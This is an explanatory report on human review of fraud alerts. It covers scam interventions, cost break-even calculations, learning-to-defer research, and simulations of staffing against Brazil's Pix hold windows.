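Scammers can also prepare victims for a warning. *Digital fraud interventions are failing scam victims*, an article by a firm that handles victims' cases, gives the example of an alert that the payee's name doesn't match the account. The scammer mentions the alert in advance and says the account is new and the bank's systems take 24 hours to update. When the alert appears, the scammer looks well informed.

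Unlike a fixed warning, a member of staff can respond to that explanation. The firm believes that requiring a conversation almost always stops this type of scam, and it reports far fewer cases against companies that phone their customers. But it gains from arguing that banks should have done more, and it sees only the people who bring it a case, so it can't tell from its caseload how many customers took a call and paid anyway.

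The public is less convinced. In the same survey, 73% doubted that making customers ring their bank would be effective. Neither their opinion nor the firm's is a measurement of what happens on the calls.

BankSafe compared trained staff with untrained staff, so it doesn't show whether a call works better than an on-screen warning. A bank could test this by randomly giving customers with flagged payments either a warning or a call. It would then need to count both the scams customers later reported and the legitimate payments they abandoned.

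### Honest customers and victims who pay anyway

According to Gunther, trained staff succeed in half of their interventions. Suppose a bank phones 1,000 customers, and 15% of the payments are scams, as in the merchant's review band. At that rate, the bank stops 75 scams, another 75 victims pay anyway, and staff question 850 customers making legitimate payments, or about 11 for every scam stopped.

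If a payment is legitimate, a short conversation bothers the customer much less than a refusal would, and a grandmother buying a car can usually clear up the suspicion herself. Some customers will still resent being questioned. Teaster told KFF Health News that financial institutions used to emphasize customers' autonomy more, including their freedom to make poor choices.

A private person who says "it's none of your business" can sound just like a victim following instructions. ProSight advises staff not to push too hard, but to report the suspicion to the authorities and mention the customer's reluctance to talk. The report may help investigators if the customer is a real victim, but it leaves a false alarm on record for a customer who was not being scammed.

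Victims who ignore the advice may have trouble getting their money back. Under Britain's refund rules, customers should take notice of interventions by their bank or the police, according to Which?'s *What to do if you fall victim to a bank transfer scam*. A bank therefore needs an accurate record of what its staff said, because "we warned the customer" could mean anything from a detailed conversation to a single scripted question.

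### Can scammers deceive the staff too?

Scammers often deceive staff through the customer. If trained staff fail in half of their interventions, a convincing or stubborn victim is already a serious weakness, even when scammers use no new technology.

Cloned voices make some of these conversations harder, but they are more useful to scammers earlier, for persuading the customer. A scammer who has done that doesn't need to imitate the customer to the bank. KFF Health News gives the example of a supposed grandson who urgently needs $5,000 in gift cards and sounds just like the real one. The customer will then sincerely tell the bank that they have spoken to their grandson. To correct that belief, staff need the customer to ring the grandson on his usual number, because judging whether the customer is honest won't reveal the mistake.

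A criminal can also use a cloned voice to ring the bank and pose as the customer, in which case the fraud is unauthorised. Staff should therefore treat a familiar voice as weak evidence of identity and call back on the number the bank already holds. Calling back fails if the criminal has the customer's phone. Fraud with stolen devices rose by 112% in 2025, according to BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions, quoted in the UK Finance report.

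Gunther recommends another safeguard, a trusted contact whom the customer names in advance for the bank to consult when something seems wrong. This would work well against a scammer posing as a grandson. It could backfire in the cases that BankSafe staff stopped most often, because the relative taking the money may be the person the customer named.

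## Which cases are worth sending to a person?

Staff can study the order or ring the customer in only a small share of cases. The value of a review is how much it improves on the decision software would have made alone, so choosing which cases to review has to start with that automatic decision.

### The break-even point for one order

Suppose an order worth $V$ has a probability $p$ of being fraudulent. For the online merchant, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of approving a fraud at 3 times the order's value and the cost of refusing an honest customer at 0.8 times. Approving the order therefore loses $3pV$ on average, and refusing it loses $0.8(1-p)V$. Refusing is cheaper when

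$$3p > 0.8(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{0.8}{3.8} \approx 21\%.$$

The order's value cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a $20 order and a $2,000 one.

Orders in the merchant's review band had a 15% chance of fraud on average, so software acting alone should approve them. On a $100 order, that loses $45 on average (refusing would lose $68). If an analyst catches a share $c$ of the fraud and wrongly refuses a share $w$ of the honest orders, the average loss is

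$$3p(1-c)V + 0.8(1-p)wV.$$

With the model's score, the merchant's analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud and wrongly refused 12% of honest orders. On a $100 order, their decisions lose the merchant an average of $23 from missed fraud and $8 from refused customers, or $31 in total. Review is therefore worth about $14 per order, before wages and the cost of delay.

This is an average over many orders and ignores escalation. It also assumes analysts are as accurate on expensive orders as on cheap ones. The margin of error on the 49.3% is about 11 points, which puts the value of review between $9 and $19.

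The cost of a missed fraud matters even more. If it equalled the order's value, the lowest figure the researchers tried, review would lose nearly $1 an order. At 4.5 times the order's value, review would be worth about $25 an order. At 6 times, the highest figure, that would fall to $14, because software could then avoid most of the damage by refusing every order.

### Small orders and weaker reviewers

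A $20 order takes about as long to review as a $2,000 one, but reviewing it can save much less money. The table applies the analysts' error rates from the two merchant experiments to orders with a 15% chance of fraud, assuming each review costs $1 in wages. Analysts averaged 51 seconds per order with the score, so $1 per review would be about $70 an hour.

| Source of the error rates | Fraud caught | Honest orders refused | Value of reviewing a $100 order, before wages | Smallest order worth reviewing |
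|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with the score | 49.3% | 12.0% | $14 | $7 |
| Second experiment, details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | $9 | $11 |
| Second experiment, score and irrelevant facts | 29.9% | 9.5% | $7 | $14 |
| First experiment, details only | 36% | 15.7% | $6 | $18 |
| First experiment, with the score | 25% | 19.6% | −$2 | none |

Analysts in the bottom row would do harm even if they worked for nothing. For review to beat automatic approval, an analyst must be more likely to refuse a fraudulent order than an honest one by a factor of at least

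$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{0.8(1-p)}{3p}.$$

At a 15% chance of fraud, the required factor is 1.5. The analysts in the top row reached 4.1 and those in the bottom row 1.3. At a 5% chance of fraud, the required factor is 5.1, which none of them reached, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 266. An analyst who reviewed every order would turn away so many honest customers that the shop would be better off without the review.

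A similar calculation gives an upper limit, above which software does better by refusing the order. With the top row's error rates, review beats both automatic approval and automatic refusal when the chance of fraud is between about 6% and 32%. Review saves the most at the 21% threshold, about $24 on a $100 order. Wages narrow the range for small orders. For a $10 order and a review that costs $1, it runs from about 12% to 27%, and for orders under about $4, review is not worthwhile at any chance of fraud.

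The figures above treat the review band as a single group with a 15% fraud rate. Suppose the model could split the band in half, with 5% fraud in one half and 25% in the other. Software would approve the safer half and refuse the riskier one, and its average loss on a $100 order would fall from $45 to $37.50. Reviewing every order would still lose an average of $31, so review would save $6.50 per order instead of $14.

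Reviewing only the riskier half would lose the merchant about $30, which is slightly better than reviewing every case and takes half the work. In the safer half, the fraud that analysts catch is worth less than the honest orders they refuse. This assumes that analysts have the same error rates in both halves, which nobody has measured.

### The least certain case may be the wrong one to send

If analysts were equally accurate on every order, the best ones to send to them would be those closest to the 21% threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on human–AI collaboration, traces the general idea of handing over a model's least certain cases to Chow's 1970 work. It also describes a 2018 objection by Madras and colleagues that people may be just as inaccurate on those cases as the model.

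Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two orders. On order A, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the analyst 52%, perhaps because the customer is new and has no history. On order B, the model has an 80% chance and the analyst 95%, because the analyst recognises the delivery address as a hotel that guests often use. With no review, the expected number of correct decisions is 1.35. Sending the analyst order A, the model's less certain case, lowers it to 1.32, while sending order B raises it to 1.50.

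Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding itself and handing over to a person. The system needs a record of past cases, each with its details $x$, the person's verdict $m(x)$ and the true outcome $y$. If $h(x)$ is the model's own verdict, and $d(x)$ is 1 when the system hands over the case and 0 when it doesn't, then training tries to minimise the expected number of errors:

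$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-d(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + d(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule sends a case to the person whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. The number of errors changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise by gradual adjustment, so in practice researchers minimise a smooth substitute.

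Some evidence supports letting software choose which cases to send to a person. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI delegates well to people, but people don't delegate well to AI. It also reports that a plain confidence threshold is good enough only under restrictive conditions.

The training data is harder to get. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that learning to defer often requires a human verdict on every training case, or true outcomes that don't depend on the reviewers. Fraud records can lack both. Usually only a fraction of cases reach an analyst, and the recorded outcome is often just the analyst's conclusion. A system trained on such records would learn to treat analysts as always right and would tend to send them every case.

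Learned rules can also go wrong when the data is good. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned rules with five measures of a model's uncertainty, using about 101,000 eye images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Both learned rules worked at low deferral rates, but one deteriorated once it deferred more than about 15% of images and the other beyond about 40%. One had learned to defer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not the model would have got them wrong. With three of the five uncertainty measures, the model's accuracy on the remaining images rose as it deferred more, as it should. When the researchers added noise to the images, this was true of only two of the five, and one of the learned rules made the model's results worse at every deferral rate.

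That is a warning for fraud teams, whose data also changes. But the study scored each method only on the images the model kept, so it didn't test whether the methods sent people the cases people are good at. As a possible compromise, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes using uncertainty estimates to switch between deferral rules as conditions change.

### Sharing alerts among nine analysts

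With several reviewers, the system also has to assign each case to one of them. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one alert. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first alert and 90% about the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system takes the alerts in order and gives each to the best person available, Ana gets the first and Ben the second, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80, because Ana's advantage over Ben is 30 percentage points on the second alert and only 5 on the first.

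In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built DeCCaF, a method that fraud teams can use to decide which cases to send to a person. They tested it on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent.

A model was trained on three months of applications to raise alerts. Over the next four months, each alert went to one of nine simulated analysts, chosen at random, which is closer to how a real team works than having every analyst judge every case. Each analyst gave about 2,900 verdicts.

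DeCCaF then trains two further models on the alerts. One, a classifier, estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. The other, the human expertise model, uses the details of an application and the identity of an analyst to estimate the chance that the analyst will judge it correctly. Using one expertise model for the whole team lets DeCCaF learn from what the analysts have in common, which helps when there is little data on each of them. Training gives more weight to the costlier type of error.

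Finally, a solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. Let $\hat P_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$ (an analyst or the classifier) gets case $i$ right, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ gets that case and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases that $j$ takes. The solver looks for

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_j \hat P_{ij} A_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i A_{ij} = H_j.$$

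The two conditions ensure that each case has exactly one decision-maker and that each decision-maker gets their set number of cases. The capacities are used only in this last step, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. The researchers train the classifier separately for the same reason. Some methods train it together with the deferral rule, which allows it to be less accurate on the cases likely to be handed over. If half the team were away, the classifier would have to decide some of those cases and would perform badly on them.

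The main alternative, one-vs-all, trains a separate model of each analyst on that analyst's cases alone. It gives each alert to the analyst with the highest estimated chance of being right, or to the next best if that analyst can't take more cases. The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

| Honest applications flagged | Wrong refusals that cost as much as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
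|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six scenarios. It was significantly better than one-vs-all in five, and the comparison was inconclusive in the sixth (the top row). Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which is about the difference in cost between DeCCaF and one-vs-all.

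One missed fraud costs the merchant as much as 3.75 wrong refusals, and the closest rows are those with a ratio of 3.5. In those rows, random assignment cut the classifier's losses by 13%. DeCCaF raised the saving to between 28% and 30%, so assigning cases carefully added about as much to the saving as using analysts at all.

In the two scenarios where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 wrong refusals, the expertise model was worse than chance at ranking decisions by how likely an analyst was to get them right. DeCCaF still clearly beat random assignment in one of them, so some of its advantage probably came from choosing suitable cases for the classifier rather than from predicting when analysts would be right.

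The test also fixed in advance the share of alerts that the classifier and each analyst would decide, which averaged a tenth each. Its costs left out wages, so DeCCaF shows how to use a team that a bank already pays for, while the $14 calculation is about whether the merchant should pay for one.

A better way of assigning alerts can be unfair to the analysts. The best analyst may get the hardest alerts, make more mistakes as a result, and look worse at the next appraisal. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh data for retraining.

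### Fifty analysts who don't exist

FiFAR, an earlier dataset by much of the same team, gave a less encouraging result. Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts judging applications from the same bank-account data. "Standard" analysts based their decisions on the model's score and an average of about twelve facts. The other groups were variations on these analysts: "model-agreeing" analysts relied heavily on the score, "sparse" analysts used fewer facts, and "unfair" analysts were more likely to wrongly refuse older customers.

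The researchers set up 300 test scenarios, varying the size of each batch, the share of cases that analysts could take, and how many analysts were absent. In the simplest method, software refused the highest-scoring 5% of each batch, assigned the next-highest to analysts at random, and approved the rest. Two learned methods sent the analysts the same cases but were designed to match each case to the right analyst.

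When the pool included all four groups of analysts, random assignment had the lowest losses under every combination of settings. Its losses ranged from 746 to 768 on the study's cost scale, compared with 765 to 790 for the learned methods and 918 for the model alone. The better learned method beat random assignment only when the pool consisted entirely of model-agreeing, sparse or unfair analysts, whose behaviour is simpler to predict. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one.

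Learned assignment did have one advantage, in how it affected older applicants. The model alone wrongly refused them about three times as often as younger ones. Random assignment widened this gap slightly, while the learned method that assigned whole batches at once left it about the same or narrowed it a little.

DeCCaF later beat random assignment on the same kind of data, but it had nine analysts to model instead of 50 and could also choose which cases went to the classifier. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which change explains the better result. A bank with a large team and few confirmed frauds should at least test random assignment before paying for a more complex method.

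Neither study can show that real analysts improve on a model, because the analysts in both are simulated. The researchers produce each verdict by taking the true answer and reversing it with a probability that depends on the facts of the application and the model's score. The simulated analyst therefore has information about the true answer that the model lacks. The researchers assume this advantage, but whether real reviewers have it is one of the main uncertainties about human review.

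The assumed error rates can still be realistic. In one DeCCaF scenario with costs like the merchant's, the simulated analysts caught about 51% of the fraud and wrongly refused about 19% of honest applicants. The merchant's real analysts, working from the order details alone, had rates of 49% and 19%. But deciding which analyst should review a case depends on which cases each one gets wrong, and similar average rates don't make the simulated pattern of mistakes realistic.

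Real analysts may also be harder to predict. In the first merchant experiment, pairs of analysts who had the score agreed no more often than they would by chance. A system could learn which cases to send to whom if the analysts disagreed because they had different specialities, but not if they were just inconsistent. According to FiFAR, anyone deploying such a system would need data from real experts.

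### Should a tired analyst get the next case?

DeCCaF treats an analyst's hundredth alert of the day like the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption in a method called FALCON. It keeps count of how many cases a person has had, $\rho$, in a session of $L$ cases, and assumes that the person's accuracy $w$ follows a curve:

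$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{while warming up, } \rho \le \hat\rho L \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to a peak early in the session, and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is steepest at $\bar\rho L$ cases, and $k$ controls how sudden the fall is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, a person would be right 90% of the time at the start, almost always by the tenth case, 85% of the time by the 75th, and about 70% by the 120th.

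Handing a case to an analyst now makes them slightly less reliable later. An easy alert may use up attention that a difficult one needs in the afternoon. FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, receiving a reward for each correct decision and a penalty if the analyst's workload leaves a set range.

On four image collections, including colon tissue and everyday objects, FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods at every division of work between person and machine. However, the people were simulated, with the kind of fatigue that FALCON is designed to handle. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session, even if they take a break.

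Loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender added less value at peak hours, which is some evidence that fatigue affects financial decisions. But nobody has published a curve like this for fraud analysts, and its shape would determine when to stop sending them cases. A bank could estimate one by slipping alerts with known outcomes into the queue at different times of day.

### When a language model disagrees with the score

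Some banks now have a language-model agent investigate uncertain cases before any person sees them, and must then decide which of the agent's verdicts a person should check. Sharma tried making that choice on a set of 60 simulated payments, of which an agent had judged 39 correctly and a conventional classifier 43.

The agent could pass a case to a person, but it never did. It disagreed with the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment that the classifier had classified as fraudulent, and it was wrong six times. One of those six errors was a fraudulent payment of 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the payment a 68% chance of fraud, but the agent cleared it because it resembled a legitimate past payment more closely than a fraudulent one.

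Sharma then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was fairly decisive (at most 0.35 or at least 0.65). The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. But Sharma devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

Even if a reviewer had corrected both errors, the total would have been 41 correct decisions, two fewer than the classifier made on its own. Sending all eight disagreements to a reviewer who was always right would have raised the total to 45. In another 15 cases, the agent and the classifier made the same mistake, so no rule based on disagreement could have caught them.

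### Checking the cases that nobody reviews

Every rule so far depends on estimated probabilities, and a bank can't trust those without checking some of the cases that software decides alone. Deng proposes that a bank audit a random sample of these cases and let software act only in the score ranges where recent audits show few enough errors. Analysts review everything else, so a case may need review because the bank lacks evidence about similar cases, even if the model's confidence is high.

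For each range of scores, the method calculates the highest error rate consistent with the audits, then adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since. If the total is below the manager's limit, software may decide the cases in that range. Deng proves that some assumption about the pace of change is unavoidable, because old outcomes alone can't guarantee anything about today's cases.

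A lower limit on the fraud rate requires more audits. In the simplest version of Deng's test, a bank needs about 300 audited payments, with no fraud among them, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of automatically approved payments are fraudulent. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000.

Deng tried the method on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits, setting the allowance for change to zero. Software could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, but the total review work came to 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases. In the third dataset, over half of that work was auditing decisions that software had made. Auditing less would have freed analysts in the short run, but the evidence that lets software take over would have taken longer to gather.

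## What does it cost to wait for a reviewer?

Choosing the right cases to review only helps if an analyst reaches them in time. An online shop can hold the goods until someone has checked the order, but a bank sending an instant payment has much less time. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025, worth more than R$35 trillion (about US$6.3 trillion), according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Pix Refund Dispute Window Now 80 Days* (2026).

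Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* sets service targets for banks to tell half of payers the result of their payment within 6 seconds and 99% within 10. Settlement is final, so the payer's bank can't simply take the money back if the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

### Stolen money moves on within minutes

A victim can still ask for a refund through the Special Refund Mechanism (Mecanismo Especial de Devolução, or MED). The victim's bank reports the fraud, and the receiving bank blocks whatever is left in the account and returns it if the claim is upheld. In 2025 the scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims, according to central bank data in *PixSim*. Another 52% was unrecoverable because the account was empty, and 30% was still missing after partial refunds.

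(The 9% leaves out a second route. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* allows the receiving bank to block suspicious money for up to 72 hours on its own initiative, without waiting for a victim to complain.)

*PixSim* retells a case from the central bank's training material that shows why so little is left. Money from five victims arrived in four mule accounts, and the mules forwarded it two to four minutes later. It then passed through one collecting account and about twenty more. In under five hours, R$863,000 moved through four transfers.

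Banks take one to three minutes to notify each other of a fraud, so even a victim who realised the mistake immediately would have almost no time. Most victims take much longer. PixSim assumes that about a third of victims report quickly, with a median delay of 20 minutes, and that the median for the rest is five days.

The central bank upgraded the refund scheme in stages during 2026, and banks can now trace money beyond the first account. Recovery rose to 14% between February and April, before tracing became compulsory. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from the new rules, because the claims changed too. There were 32% fewer full refunds than in an average month of 2025, but their average size rose from R$604 to R$1,574. PixSim's projected recovery rate with tracing is about 24%, which would still leave victims without most of their money. That projection is based on a guess about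 how many accounts the money passes through.

### Thirty minutes by day, sixty at night

Brazilian banks therefore need to stop fraud before the payment settles. The central bank's manual gives them up to 30 minutes to authorise a suspicious payment between 8:00 and 20:00 on working days, and up to 60 minutes at all other times. While it checks, the bank must notify the customer and offer the option to cancel. A central bank director quoted by CriptoFácil said the bank may use this time to contact the customer or ask for further authentication, and will refuse the payment if it remains highly suspicious.

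An alert expires if this period, the hold window, ends before anyone has reviewed it. PixSim's developers take the rules to mean that an expired payment must go through. The manual's section on holds sets a maximum time for authorisation but does not specify what happens when it runs out.

When there are too few analysts, some flagged payments reach their deadline unreviewed, and the bank must release or refuse them by default. If it releases them, some victims lose money that a reviewer might have saved. If it refuses them, it turns away honest customers, who usually far outnumber the victims among the people flagged.

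A hold might also prevent some scams without any review, if the customer uses the half-hour to ring a relative and then cancels. PixSim leaves out this effect, which would be worth measuring, although a scammer still on the phone will presumably give the customer a reason for the delay.

### When 60 alerts arrive and 50 get reviewed

Suppose each review takes six minutes, so five analysts can clear 50 alerts an hour, and 60 arrive. After an hour, 10 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes for an analyst. If $\lambda$ is the number of alerts arriving per hour, $\mu$ the number that the team can clear, and $t$ the number of hours since the queue began, the wait for a new alert is

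$$W = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}.$$

The wait reaches 30 minutes after two and a half hours, when 25 alerts are in the queue. It would reach the 60-minute limit after five hours.

A sixth analyst would raise capacity to 60 an hour, just enough on average. But alerts arrive in bursts and some reviews take longer than six minutes, so a team with no spare capacity will still fall behind at times. Backlogs also outlast the rush that caused them. If arrivals drop to 40 an hour once the wait reaches 30 minutes, five analysts need another two and a half hours to clear the queue.

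If the rush continues, at least ten alerts an hour must expire. More can easily expire if analysts take the oldest alert first, because each alert then reaches them just before its window closes. An analyst who starts a six-minute review with two minutes left will finish after the payment has gone through. The bank could avoid most of this waste by skipping alerts that are too close to expiry, and reduce its losses by reviewing the largest and most suspicious payments first.

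### Four ways to use the same analysts

PixSim simulates all of this with 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million payments a month. It includes a deadline for the reviewer and irreversible payments, both of which most research on learning to defer leaves out. Its inputs come from central bank data where possible. Four parameters are tuned to match published figures for 2025, and the rest are listed as assumptions.

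The finished simulator gave a refund rate of 9.6% for 2025, close to the real 9.0%. For February to April 2026, it gave 11.4%, but the real rate was 14.2%. The developers reported this mismatch and did not adjust the model to remove it.

In each run, a model learns from ten days of simulated payments and then scores the next 20 days' payments. It uses what the payer's bank can see, including the age and recent activity of the receiving account. The developers compared four policies on the same 20 simulated populations, with six analysts:

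- Let every payment through.
- Hold payments above a fixed score for review, up to an hourly maximum.
- Hold payments for review, but raise the required score as the queue gets longer.
- Hold payments above a fixed score, and automatically block those above a second, higher score.

The table shows what happened to the victims' money.

| Policy | Stopped before leaving the victim's bank | Stopped at a later transfer | Returned afterwards | Lost |
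|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 0% | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| Review only, fixed threshold | 32.4% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 40.8% |
| Review only, queue-aware | 51.6% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Review and automatic blocking | 56.5% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 12.1% |

Automatic blocking had the lowest losses because it kept the most suspicious payments out of the queue, so the analysts could spend their time on the less obvious ones.

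Part of automatic blocking's lead depends on other banks, however. Stopping the money at a later transfer requires the mule's bank to apply the same policy, and PixSim assumes that every bank in Brazil does. Its simulated mules may also be easier to spot than real ones. For a bank acting alone, the relevant measure is the share stopped before the money left the victim's bank, where automatic blocking leads the queue-aware policy by only five points.

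### What happens with fewer analysts?

The developers then changed the staffing. In one test, they kept the same number of analyst hours but spread them evenly over the day, instead of matching them to the flow of payments as in the main runs. In another, they halved the team to three.

| Staffing | Lost, fixed threshold | Lost, queue-aware | Lost, with blocking | Alerts expired, queue-aware | Alerts expired, with blocking |
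|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, matched to demand | 40.8% | 22.1% | 12.1% | about 1% | 2% |
| Same hours, spread evenly | 43.4% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 3% | 52% |
| Three analysts | 52.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% | 12% | 77% |

Matching shifts to demand cut the blocking policy's expiry rate from 52% to 2% without adding any working hours. As a simpler example, suppose 90 alerts an hour arrive by day and 30 by night, and each analyst can review 10 an hour. Six analysts on each shift would fall behind by 30 alerts an hour all day, then have nothing to do for half the night. Nine by day and three by night could keep up on both shifts.

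With half as many analysts, the policy with blocking lost its advantage. It still sent them every payment above its threshold, even when no one was free. The queue-aware policy sent fewer, so analysts reviewed most of them in time. It stopped 40% of the victims' money before it left their bank, compared with 24% for the policy with blocking. A short-staffed bank acting alone would therefore have done much better with the queue-aware policy.

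Three analysts should have had time to review about 60% of the alerts that the blocking policy sent them, but 77% expired. The analysts in PixSim worked in order of arrival, so many of the reviews they should have had time for may have started too late to finish before the alerts expired.

The share of alerts that expired rose quickly as the team shrank. In ten of the runs, it was 2% with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. Removing the sixth analyst raised losses from 13% to 18% of the victims' money, an increase of about R$160,000 over 20 days. If each place on the team is staffed around the clock, the sixth analyst saved about R$340 (US$61) per hour of work.

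With four analysts, the queue-aware policy seemed to do better than the policy with blocking, losing 24% compared with 29%. The developers decided what would count as confirmation, then tested this on ten new runs. The gap shrank to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The results show that short staffing removes the advantage of the policy with blocking on total losses, but not that it gives the queue-aware policy an advantage.

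### The review time and accuracy are assumptions

All these figures depend on the accuracy and the six-minute median review time that PixSim's developers assumed for the analysts. Real review times range from less than a minute per order at the online merchant to an average of 15 minutes at JD.com before its reviewers had help from a language model.

If reviews took 12 minutes instead of six, six analysts would clear about as many cases as three do in the main simulation. A bank with slower reviews should therefore look at the half-team results even if it has a full team.

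The assumption that analysts wrongly refuse only 3% of honest payments has less effect on the total. Another assumption in PixSim is that refusing an honest payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the payment. At the 3% rate, analysts' wrong refusals under the blocking policy did about R$29,000 of harm over 20 days, when victims had R$3.25 million at stake. At 12%, the rate for the merchant's analysts, the harm would be about R$115,000. The combined cost of fraud and wrong refusals would then rise from 13% to about 16% of the money at stake, still far below the 78.5% lost with no intervention.

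The quality of the scores matters more. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC averaged 0.95 in the main runs. When the developers added noise that reduced it to 0.82, the policy with blocking lost 57% of the victims' money instead of 12%. There is no public figure for the AUC of real banks' models. The developers also describe their absolute loss figures as optimistic.

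At an AUC of 0.70, so many payments had the maximum score that the policy blocked about 423,000 honest ones in 20 days. By PixSim's measure, the harm was more than seven times all the money victims had at stake, so it would have been better to let every payment through.

More fraud can also overwhelm the team. With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, no policy stopped more than 16% of the victims' money before it left their bank.

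### What does a hold cost an honest payer?

PixSim counts harm to honest customers only when a bank refuses their payment. If a payment goes through after a 29-minute wait, the simulation counts no harm, though the customer may have spent that time standing at a shop counter.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many people would have to wait. Under the policy with blocking, analysts refused 361 honest payments in 20 days. If that was 3% of the honest payments they reviewed, they must have held about 12,000, or roughly one in every 2,000 payments in the simulation. Even if each wait cost the customer only R$5, the total would be R$60,000, about twice the harm from those refusals. The R$5 is invented, but an estimate that ignores the delay could miss most of the cost to honest payers.

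Waits at night may get longer in Brazil. A resolution of the Banco Central do Brasil already sets a default limit of R$1,000 on the total that one individual can transfer to others between 20:00 and 6:00, though customers can ask to raise it. *Banco Central estuda interligar Pix com sistemas de outros países* (2026) describes a report in which the central bank argued that large payments outside business hours were still going through without careful checks, because each bank sets its own criteria for suspicion.

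The central bank is studying whether to require more time to check large overnight payments, according to Correio do Brasil's *BC poderá reter pagamentos feitos por PIX, na madrugada* (2026). The hold could last up to 72 hours, but the bank has not decided which amounts or hours it would cover. Banks have smaller security teams at night, and many have supported the idea since hackers diverted about R$800 million through a software supplier, C&M Software. Some fintech companies fear that slower payments would hurt their business.

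A longer hold would let the day shift review the night's alerts. Under the present limit, somebody has to review a payment made at 2:00 by 3:00. With a longer hold, the review could wait until the day shift arrives at 8:00, but every honest customer whose payment the bank had flagged would have to wait too. Employing another analyst at night would avoid that wait.

Better scores might help without either change. The central bank is testing its own fraud score with a sample of banks and plans to set minimum criteria for suspicion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Tests Fraud Scores for Pix Payments* (2026). It has not announced when it will introduce the score. The central bank would calculate the score in real time for all payments, using system-wide data that no single bank has, according to TNOnline's *BC destaca oito itens na agenda de segurança do Pix em relatório*.

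Marking a person as a suspected fraudster can do far more harm than holding one payment. Since September 2025, banks have had to reject all Pix payments, except refunds, to or from any of their own customers they mark this way. Under a change announced a year later and reported in Veja's *Entenda as mudanças no Pix anunciadas pelo Banco Central*, customers can request a review, which the bank must complete within seven days. An innocent customer could therefore be unable to use Pix at that bank for a week.

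Relying on refunds instead of holds can also cost honest people money, because fraudsters can abuse the refund scheme. The Rio Times describes a trick in which a fraudster pays a shop, claims the payment was a mistake, and persuades the shop to send the money back in a new transfer. The fraudster then reports the original payment as fraud. If the bank accepts the claim, the shop loses the money twice. Since September 2026, recipients have had 80 days to contest such refunds, up from 30.

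### Ten seconds in the EU, four business days in Britain

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, requires an instant euro transfer to reach the recipient within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order. Ten seconds is far too short for human review, so if a bank has doubts, its software has to refuse the payment. The bank can also act before the customer confirms, for instance by checking whether the recipient's name matches the account, which the regulation requires.

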